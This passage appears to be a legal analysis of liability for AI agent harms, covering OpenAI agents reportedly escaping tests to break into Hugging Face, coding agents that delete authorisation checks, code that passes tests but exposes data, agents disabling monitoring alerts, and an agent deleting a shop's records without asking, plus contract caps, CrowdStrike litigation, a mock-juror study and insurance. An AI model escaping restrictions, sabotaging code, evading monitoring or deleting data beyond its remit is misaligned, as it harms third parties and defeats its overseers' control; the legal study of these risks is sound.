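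A court could look for the relevant knowledge in the people who built the system. Singapore's Court of Appeal did this in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. One party could cancel the trades only if the other had known of the mistake, so the court examined what the programmer knew and expected up to the time of the trades. Those programs always responded the same way to the same input, so their behaviour reflected the programmer's choices fairly closely. OpenAI's researchers did not choose Hugging Face as a target, so a court that examined their knowledge would probably return to what they knew about the risk of escape.

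Attributing the agents' purpose to their operator would also give companies a reason to record less of their agents' reasoning, or to train models to write blander accounts of what they were doing. OpenAI monitors its agents' written reasoning to detect misconduct, and it published some of the most damaging passages. Under such a rule, each of those passages could make an accident count as an intentional wrong.

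### Continuing after warnings

The remaining way to prove more than negligence is to show that OpenAI was reckless in continuing the tests. Regardless of the agents' intentions, OpenAI was reckless if its people knew of a serious risk that agents would escape and damage someone else's systems, and showed indifference to that risk by not taking an easy precaution.

The case could depend on which precaution OpenAI failed to take. Suppose, with invented figures, that after the late-May sighting there was a one-in-ten chance that agents would break into another company before the testing finished, and that such a break-in would cost $50 million. The expected loss was then $5 million. If OpenAI could have removed the risk by isolating the tests more completely, at a cost of $100,000 in staff time and delay, it saved that money by accepting an expected loss fifty times as large. That could well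 be reckless. If the only effective precaution was to stop all such testing for two months, at a cost of $4 million, continuing was still careless, because the precaution cost less than the expected loss. But OpenAI would have had a substantial reason to continue, and its choice would be hard to describe as indifference.

Whether OpenAI was reckless also depends on what its staff believed. The July repairs are its best answer to that charge, because a company that does not care about a risk does not usually rebuild the system that caused it. If the security team honestly believed that the repairs had lowered the chance of a break-in to one in 10,000, the expected loss it foresaw was only $5,000. A claimant would reply that the agents had already found several ways around their restrictions, so anyone who knew that history should have expected them to find another. The leaders who restarted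 the tests may not have known that history. On OpenAI's version of events, its failure to tell them about the May sightings looks like serious negligence, but recklessness would be difficult to prove without further evidence.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of having "ignored or missed" the signs of escape. Someone who ignores a warning has understood it and may be reckless, while someone who misses it is at most negligent. Records showing who read the 27 June alert and what they wrote to each other about it could therefore be the most important evidence in the case.

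Pusateri's point that other labs have the same problem is a weak defence, because under *The T.J. Hooper* a whole industry can be careless. In *Bring On the AI Lawsuits*, Uren (2026) regards the recent break-ins as closer to foreseeable failures that reasonable controls would have prevented. He notes that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, and that Google's Gemini reportedly hacked three companies during a test in May. Most of these disclosures came after the attack on Hugging Face, so they are little evidence of what OpenAI should have known beforehand. However, they make it much harder for any lab to argue that the next escape was unforeseeable.

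| Whose state of mind counts | What a claimant must prove | Main evidence on Hugging Face | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's people, for knowing access | Someone knew that agents were entering other people's systems, or deliberately avoided finding out | Staff saw unauthorised internet access in late May | Nobody is known to have linked the agents to Hugging Face before 20 July |
| The agents | They treated the access as unauthorised, and the law counts this as OpenAI's knowledge | The agents' messages and reasoning | No established rule attributes it to OpenAI |
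| OpenAI's people, for recklessness | They knew of a serious risk of escape and went without an easy precaution | The decision of 27 June and the restart in July | Staff may not have understood the risk, or may have trusted the repairs |

Recklessness would not be enough for LASST's computer-crime claim, which requires knowledge of the unauthorised access rather than disregard of a risk of it. Proof of recklessness would help Hugging Face more if it sued in tort. In California, a claimant seeking punitive damages from a company must show by clear and convincing evidence that an officer, director or managing agent was responsible for, or approved, a conscious disregard of others' rights or safety. A decision by on-call staff could contribute to an award of compensation but would probably not justify punitive damages unless someone senior had approved it.

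One objection to relying on warnings is that it favours companies that do not look for them. A lab with no monitoring would have had no alert to ignore on 27 June. The law partly answers this by treating someone who knows facts that make a danger obvious as if they knew of the danger. A lab that removes a model's safeguards and tells it to hack already knows many of those facts. Failing to monitor such a test is also careless in itself, and Bonta can cite OpenAI's safety policy as evidence that the company thought monitoring was necessary.

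### A vulnerability that an agent seems to insert on purpose

The agents at Hugging Face were clearly breaking in, but an agent that writes code can do harm that is much harder to interpret. Suppose the agent in the file-upload example writes the authorisation check and then deletes it. Its log contains the line "remove ownership check, needed later". The agent's tests pass, the programmer approves the change without reading it, and the thief takes the same 40,000 records.

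The log suggests sabotage, but it has several other possible explanations. The agent may have deleted the check because it made a test fail and kept the agent from finishing the task. Hidden instructions in a bug report may have told the agent to weaken the code. Or the line may mean that the check is needed later, and the agent forgot to restore it. The first explanation is quite plausible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes even the Hugging Face intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

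Suspicious text is weak proof of purpose if deliberate insertion is rare. Imagine that agents leave 100,000 access flaws in customers' software and that only 100 of them are deliberate. Suppose that half of the deliberate flaws come with a suspicious line in the log, and so do 0.5% of the accidental ones, because agents write a great many odd notes. That makes 50 deliberate flaws and about 500 accidental ones with a suspicious line. The chance that any one of them is deliberate is therefore

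50 / (50 + 500) ≈ 9%

The log alone would fall far short of showing that sabotage was more likely than not.

An expert could investigate why the agent deleted the check by repeating the task under different conditions. If the agent deletes the check in 2 of 100 runs, but in 40 of 100 when the check makes a test fail, it is almost certainly taking a shortcut. If it deletes the check mainly when the files belong to one customer, sabotage or outside interference becomes much more likely. The expert would need the same version of the model and the full record of the task, which the vendor may have but the customers will not.

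Even convincing proof of sabotage would not make the deployer an intentional wrongdoer, because nobody at the company knew the check was missing and courts have not adopted a rule that would treat the agent's purpose as the company's. Customers who built their case on the agent's motives would have to argue the hardest question in the dispute and would gain very little by winning it.

### Proving that the operator ignored a known risk

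The customers have an easier route. Suppose the company's records show that the agent removed or omitted an authorisation check in 3 of its last 150 sensitive changes. Each time, an engineer noticed, restored the check and told her manager. The manager kept using the agent and did not introduce the $20 test.

Three flaws in 150 changes is the 2% rate used earlier, so each unchecked change again carries an expected loss of $8,000. The test costs $20, one four-hundredth of that, and the manager knew why it was needed. A jury could easily find the company negligent, and could also find it reckless.

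The jury would not have to decide why the agent deleted the check. The company had a duty to protect the records and knew that the agent tended to leave them exposed, and a cheap test would have revealed the flaw whether the agent had sabotaged the code or forgotten a line. The customers could also easily show foreseeability, since a stranger reading private files was the very risk identified in the earlier reports.

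The agent's apparent purpose matters if it defeats the ordinary precaution of testing the code. An agent that forgets a check does not hide the omission, but one working against its operator might write code that behaves properly during the test and exposes the files afterwards. The customers would then have to show that the company should have guarded against an agent that conceals what it does, for example by having a separate team or tool write the tests and keep them out of the agent's reach. A small business could reasonably have thought such concealment far-fetched in 2025, but that would be harder to argue now. Boone reports that, according to Bonta, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

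Defendants may also have known different things. The model developer sees how a model behaves in training, so it may know that the model has learned to cheat when a task is difficult. A deployer that subscribes to a coding agent sees only its own changes and whatever the developer publishes. The deployer can fairly say that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face with their usual safeguards reduced, while the product it used had those safeguards in place. A developer that kept its knowledge to itself could be reckless even if the deployer had taken reasonable care.

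Once an operator finds a flaw that looks deliberate, it can restrict the agent's access and have someone else test the code without first working out whether the agent was cheating, following a stranger's instructions or making an error. If it only fixes the flaw and lets the agent carry on as before, victims of the next flaw can use the first one as evidence that the operator knew of the risk.

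## Who can recover the loss, and how it is divided

A customer who proves that the company ignored a known risk may still collect nothing. Before a jury hears about the $20 test, a judge decides whether the company owed her a duty of care covering the kind of loss she suffered. Musser complains that supporters of software liability have spent far more time on what care requires than on who owes it to whom. A contract made before the theft may also have settled who bears the loss.

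### Customers, business clients and the company

Suppose the $4 million loss in the file-upload example falls on three groups. The company spends $1 million on the investigation, the letters and lost sales. Individual customers lose $2.5 million, mostly to fraud, and business clients lose the other $500,000. One client, a rental agency, kept scans of its tenants' passports in its account and must now deal with angry tenants.

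Whether the individual customers can sue the company in negligence depends heavily on the state. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves had stolen the personal and financial details of about 62,000 current and former employees of a hospital group. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that an employer that collects such data on internet-connected computers must take reasonable care to protect it. The economic loss rule did not apply because this duty existed independently of any contract. In *Department of Labor v. McConnell* (2019), a Georgia state employee had accidentally emailed a spreadsheet of names and Social Security numbers to about 1,000 people. Georgia's Supreme Court found no general duty to safeguard personal information.

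California's Consumer Privacy Act, which covers mainly larger businesses, lets customers claim roughly $100 to $800 each if a thief takes certain unencrypted personal data because the business lacked reasonable security. They do not have to prove financial loss. If all 40,000 customers were Californians, even the lowest award to each would cost the company about $4 million in total.

English customers would probably have to rely on data protection law. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), the High Court struck out a negligence claim against a hacked retailer because legislation already imposed duties on the retailer and the claimant's distress was not damage that negligence law compensates.

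Claims against the vendor or the model developer are much weaker. In *Murray et al v. ILG Technologies, LLC et al*, law graduates sued a software company after an error led Georgia's bar examiners to tell them they had failed. A federal court held that the graduates could not sue in contract, because the company's agreement was with the Office of Bar Admissions and the graduates were not its intended beneficiaries. The economic loss rule barred their claims for negligence, strict liability and negligent design. Customers of a company that uses a coding agent would be in much the same position if they sued the agent's vendor.

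The rental agency can sue the company for breach of contract, but the company's terms probably limit what the agency can recover. The agency's tenants have no contract with the company.

| Victim | Best claim against the company | Claim against the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Individual customers | Contract, a privacy statute, or negligence in states such as Pennsylvania | Probably none for financial loss |
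| Rental agency | Contract, up to any cap | Probably none |
| The agency's tenants | A privacy statute, or negligence if the court recognises a duty to them | Probably none |
| The company itself | Not applicable | Contract, up to the vendor's cap |

### What the vendors' contracts provide

Whether the company can recover its own $1 million depends on the vendor's terms, and leading vendors have similar business terms. Under their 2025 versions, Anthropic and OpenAI supplied their services "as is", excluded liability for lost profits and other indirect losses, and limited total liability to about what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Both left the customer to decide whether an output suited its purpose and whether a person should review it before use. GitHub's terms for its Copilot assistant similarly made users responsible for any suggestions they included in their code.

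If the company pays $20,000 a year for its agent, a cap of this kind reduces its $1 million claim to $20,000. The exclusion of indirect losses might reduce it further, because the vendor would argue that lost sales, and perhaps the cost of writing to customers, are indirect. A vibe coder on a personal subscription would recover even less. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, cap liability at the greater of twelve months' payments and $100.

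All three companies do promise to defend business customers against certain claims that an agent's output infringes copyright. None made a comparable promise about insecure code. OpenAI's business terms have required customers to cover claims arising from applications they build with its services. If the 40,000 customers found a way to sue the model developer, the developer could use such a clause to seek reimbursement from the vendor, which might then look for a similar clause in its contract with the company.

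A term in the vendor's contract that makes the company responsible for reviewing output does not bind the people whose records the thief took. They could even use the term against the company, since it shows that the vendor had told the company not to rely on unreviewed code.

Courts do not always enforce these limits. In England, a business that uses its own standard terms to limit liability for negligence must show that the limit is reasonable. American courts usually enforce the limits that businesses agree to, but many will not enforce a cap that protects a grossly negligent party. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), an alarm company's dispatcher had disregarded fire signals from a Manhattan skyscraper. New York's highest court explained that gross negligence defeats both a clause that excludes liability and one that limits it to a nominal sum. In New York, gross negligence must amount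 to reckless indifference to the rights of others.

### *Delta v. CrowdStrike*

The largest current dispute over such a cap is between Delta and CrowdStrike, and it does not involve AI. *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (Stempel) reports that CrowdStrike's faulty update of 19 July 2024 crashed more than 8 million Windows computers and disrupted travel for 1.4 million Delta passengers. Delta says it lost $550 million but saved $50 million on fuel, a net loss of $500 million. CrowdStrike says its contract limits any damages to single-digit millions. If the limit were $5 million, Delta would recover at most 1% of its net loss.

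Delta's complaint, filed in Georgia in October 2024, therefore alleged computer trespass, fraud, a product defect and gross negligence as well as breach of contract (Delta Air Lines, 2024). CrowdStrike replied that the economic loss rule stops Delta from turning a contract dispute into tort claims (NBC Philadelphia).

Georgia defines gross negligence as failing to take even the slight care that any person of common sense, however inattentive, would take. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike had hardly tested the update and had sent it to everyone at once. On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta try to prove gross negligence. She noted Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error, and that CrowdStrike's president had said the company did something "horribly wrong".

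She also allowed the trespass claim and a narrowed fraud claim to continue. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, Delta had chosen not to receive automatic updates, and the judge accepted that it had adequately alleged that CrowdStrike knowingly accessed its systems without permission. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim.

The ruling leaves the cap in place. CRN reports that Delta's general arguments for recovering more than the contract allowed, including that the economic loss rule did not apply, did not persuade the judge. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* adds that a Georgia court can dismiss a claim at this stage only if it is certain the claim must fail. Delta has therefore won the chance to look for evidence of gross negligence, and perhaps some bargaining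 power, but not yet a right to $500 million.

In its quarterly report for the period to 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike said that discovery in the case was continuing and that it could not estimate its possible losses. It had offered settlements to some other customers, but the amounts were immaterial and its insurance would cover them.

The passengers fared worse. A federal court in Texas dismissed their class action against CrowdStrike in June 2025 because federal airline law overrides state-law claims related to airline services (CrowdStrike (2025)). An appeals court affirmed the dismissal in May 2026. Passengers who say Delta refused them full refunds have a separate suit against the airline. Victims at the end of a chain of contracts often have to sue the business they dealt with, which must then recover what it can from its supplier.

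A coding-agent vendor would resemble CrowdStrike, as Delta describes it, if it released an update that disabled the confirmation step for deleting databases without ever testing the update on a database. The resemblance would be much weaker if the vendor had tested its agent reasonably and the agent omitted an authorisation check in 2% of sensitive changes. Delta's trespass claim would also be harder to bring against a coding-agent vendor, because CrowdStrike deliberately sent out its update, whereas a vendor may not know that an agent has used access that its customer had withdrawn.

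### When a thief's crime breaks the chain of causation

In a Kentucky case from 1910, *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad*, a tank car derailed and spilled petrol into a street. A man struck a match and the vapour exploded. The court held that the railway could be liable if the man had struck the match carelessly, but not if he had meant to start a fire. The railway could foresee that somebody might light a cigar near the petrol, but it did not have to expect arson.

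Modern courts are less inclined to treat every crime as a break in the chain of causation. They usually ask whether the harm came from one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless, as the theft in the file-upload example did. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Dittman* that the crime did not relieve the hospital group of its duty, because the group had allegedly created conditions that a cybercriminal might exploit.

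Some crimes would be harder than others to connect to the missing check. If a buyer of the stolen records used them to take out loans, the fraud would be an ordinary result of identity theft. If he found a customer's address in them and attacked her at home, the company would have a serious argument that the attack was not among the risks that made its conduct careless. If an intruder instead copied the records by bribing an administrator, the missing check would not have caused the loss.

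The vendor can argue that the company's failure to test the code was an additional intervening act. This argument seems weak, since vendors know that many users approve changes without reading them. It would be stronger if the company had found the flaw and released the feature anyway.

English courts are more reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's deliberate wrong. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), the owners of an empty cinema were not liable when young intruders set it alight and the fire spread to neighbouring buildings. The owners had not known of earlier intrusions or attempts to start fires. A company that releases a flawed website has done more than leave a building empty, but an English claimant would have to show why that difference created a duty.

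### Dividing the fault

When several parties were careless, the jury gives each a percentage of the fault. Suppose the rental agency's claim has survived every obstacle so far and its loss is $100,000. The jury finds the agency 10% at fault for keeping passport scans it no longer needed, the company 60% for failing to test the feature, and the vendor 30% for the agent's design. The company is bankrupt and cannot pay anything.

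| Rule | What the agency recovers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $30,000 | The vendor pays only its own share |
| Joint and several liability | $90,000 | The vendor must pay for both defendants |
| Joint and several liability only above 50% fault | $30,000 | The vendor is below the threshold |
| Several liability, with unpaid shares redistributed | $75,000 | The agency and the vendor split the company's share in the ratio 10 to 30 |
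| Contributory negligence | $0 | Any fault by the claimant bars the claim |

The first four rows assume comparative fault, which in its pure form deducts the agency's 10%. Only a few states still use contributory negligence. Many others bar claimants whose share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%. The table's redistribution rule also has precedents. In *Ambriz v. Kress*, a California case cited by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), the court split an insolvent defendant's share two to one between a driver who was 20% at fault and a defendant who was 10% at fault.

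Under joint and several liability, the vendor could seek $60,000 from the company, but a claim against a bankrupt business is worth little. The choice of liability rule determines whether the victim or the remaining defendant bears the risk that a defendant cannot pay. Joint and several liability may be hard on a vendor that was only slightly at fault, but several liability is just as hard on a claimant who may have been less at fault than the vendor.

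The division changes if the jury may also assign fault to the thief. If it assigns him 80% and divides the rest as before, the company is left with 12%, the vendor with 6% and the agency with 2%. Under several liability, even a solvent company and vendor would owe only $18,000 between them. The larger the thief's share, the less they would owe for failing to keep him out. The Restatement avoids this result by making a defendant that failed to protect someone from a particular intentional wrong liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. States differ on whether juries may divide fault between careless and intentional wrongdoers. Arizona, for example, allows it, while Tennessee does not when the crime was the foreseeable risk that the defendant failed to prevent.

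A company cannot reduce its share by blaming its programmer. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), also cited by Nguyen and colleagues, a Pennsylvania jury found an employee 19% at fault and the employer 45%. The court added the two shares, and the 64% total put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability.

### How mock jurors reassigned the AI's blame

Verdict forms do not let jurors blame software, so real trials cannot show where that blame would go. Nguyen and colleagues investigated this in an experiment that they reported in November 2026. They recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and gave each of them two of four short cases. In every case an AI system was involved in a $100,000 loss that nobody intended:

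- a fan's fake recordings of an influencer's voice helped a scammer to stage a kidnapping;
- a man damaged his kidneys after combining an AI diet plan with a friend's advice to fast;
- an AI system revealed parts of an unpublished novel;
- an AI agent deleted a shop's business records.

In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that developed and deployed it, and the AI system itself. The study calls that company the deployer, but it corresponds to the vendor and model developer in the file-upload example. In the second phase, the researchers explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked participants to divide the fault again without it. In the third, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, then divided the fault a final time while an on-screen calculator showed the result.

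Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both cases, 69 (36%) assigned the AI some fault at least once. They blamed it most often for the leaked novel (40% of answers) and the lost data (37%), where its conduct had directly contributed to the harm.

For example, three participants each initially assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the AI company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI.

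| Participant | Victim | AI company | User | Effect of excluding the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | The company took all of the AI's share |
| P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | Everyone's share grew in proportion |
| P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | The company's share fell, and the victim and user took more |

The victim or the user took on extra fault in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). Only the user did in 31 of these, only the victim in 23, and both in 17. But this figure includes P099, who kept everyone's relative shares the same. The victim or user gained more than a proportional increase in 26 of 95 answers (27%). This 27% figure is better evidence that excluding the AI can change a juror's view of the people involved. The 73% figure matters only if one thinks the AI company should answer for the AI's entire share, as an employer does for an employee's.

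### The data-loss case

The data-loss case resembles what happened to PocketOS, except that the victim is not the agent's user. Mr V, who owns an online electronics shop, persuades his neighbour Mr U, a restaurant owner, to share a server. Mr V promises to manage it properly, but stores both businesses' data without clear labels and ignores two emails recommending a free backup service. Mr U gives the server password to an AI agent and tells it to fix his slow website, but does not mention Mr V's data. The agent finds that the server is full, assumes that order and delivery records older than a week no longer matter, and deletes them without asking. Most of them belong to Mr V, who loses $100,000 in profits and the cost of reconstructing his data.

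The researchers designed the case so that Mr V would be about half at fault, with the rest split evenly between Mr U and the AI company. They told participants that the company had no obligation to check who owned the data, but could easily have built a feature that asked for consent before deleting files.

One participant gave the agent 65% of the fault because it had deleted important data without checking with anyone. This participant put no separate blame on the AI company because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". California's AB 316 would bar the company from raising that argument as a defence, but a juror could still reason that way. Another participant gave the agent 35% but observed that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to. A claimant's lawyer would want jurors to reason like the second participant, and could encourage this by focusing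 on the missing confirmation step instead of the agent's bad judgement.

With the AI excluded, participants assigned Mr V an average share of 41%, so he would recover $59,000 under pure comparative fault if both defendants could pay. In a state with a 50% bar, however, he would face a large risk of recovering nothing. In the groups the researchers used to study such a bar, 17 of 51 answers put his share between 50% and 70%, which would bar his recovery.

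Learning the financial consequences changed few answers. Across all four cases, participants who had learned about a rule with a threshold moved 10 of their 258 answers across it, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Some of those changes look deliberate. One participant in the data-loss case lowered Mr V's share from 50% to 49%, just enough for him to recover, while giving the same reasons as before.

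Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for those who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. This would protect a victim when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victim, because the court deducts the victim's share first. Opponents might fear that jurors would invent some fault for a wealthy AI company to make it pay for everyone. Participants in the groups that learned about joint and several liability had found the AI company blameless in 58 answers, and later assigned it some fault in only two of those. This is mildly reassuring, but the numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect.

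The experiment also differed from a trial. Participants read one paragraph per case, with short statements telling them who could have prevented the harm, and heard no witnesses or lawyers. They decided alone, whereas jurors deliberate and may correct each other. All had at least a bachelor's degree, which is not true of most juries. The experiment had no control group that reconsidered its answers without being told to exclude the AI, so some participants may have changed their minds just from a second reading. The results are good evidence that many people want to blame an AI system, but weaker evidence of how much a real victim would lose as a result.

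### What insurers cover

Whether a victim with a good claim gets paid often depends on insurance. A standard American general liability policy would not help much in the file-upload example, because it covers mainly bodily injury and damage to tangible property, and the standard form excludes electronic data from its definition of tangible property. Insurers are also excluding AI more explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for the industry, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which excludes claims arising from almost any use of AI. A software contractor with such wording in its policy could lose its cover by using a coding agent for a routine job.

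Cyber policies are more promising. They commonly pay for investigating a breach, notifying customers and defending claims, and some also cover outages that no attacker caused. United Airlines says seven insurers paid its claim over the CrowdStrike outage and one, Homesite, refused to pay its $5 million share, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). United is suing Homesite. A business that loses its database to an agent's mistaken command might have a similar claim if its policy covers system failures as well as attacks and doesn't exclude AI.

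An insurer that pays for a loss can usually take over its customer's claim against whoever caused it. The insurer gets only the rights the customer had, so any cap on the vendor's liability to the customer also limits what the insurer can recover.

Some insurers now sell cover for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did at an initial assessment. Such a policy might pay if an agent's rate of access flaws rose from 2% to 10%. It would be less useful if the rate stayed at 2% and a thief found one of the flaws, as in the file-upload example.

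Insurers can make businesses more careful by refusing to cover those that lack certain precautions. Many cyber insurers already ask about multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's policy after a ransomware attack, alleging that the company had falsely said it used this precaution throughout its systems, and the company agreed to give up the policy. Such a requirement can influence a business that depends on its insurance more than the possibility of a jury verdict years later.

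Insurers' requirements for agents are at an earlier stage. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to insure AI agents, links its cover to AIUC-1, a standard that calls for independent audits and repeated testing. If many insurers adopted similar standards, a deployer would find it hard to argue that nobody expected it to test its agent. American federal courts do not let claimants use a defendant's insurance to prove carelessness, but an expert could cite the insurers' checklist as evidence that a precaution was well known and affordable.

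Such a checklist could still omit precautions that matter to victims. Insurers choose precautions that reduce the claims they pay, but the economic loss rule and contractual caps keep many victims' losses out of those claims. An insurer that never has to pay the rental agency's tenants has little reason to ask whether anyone tested who could open the tenants' passport scans.
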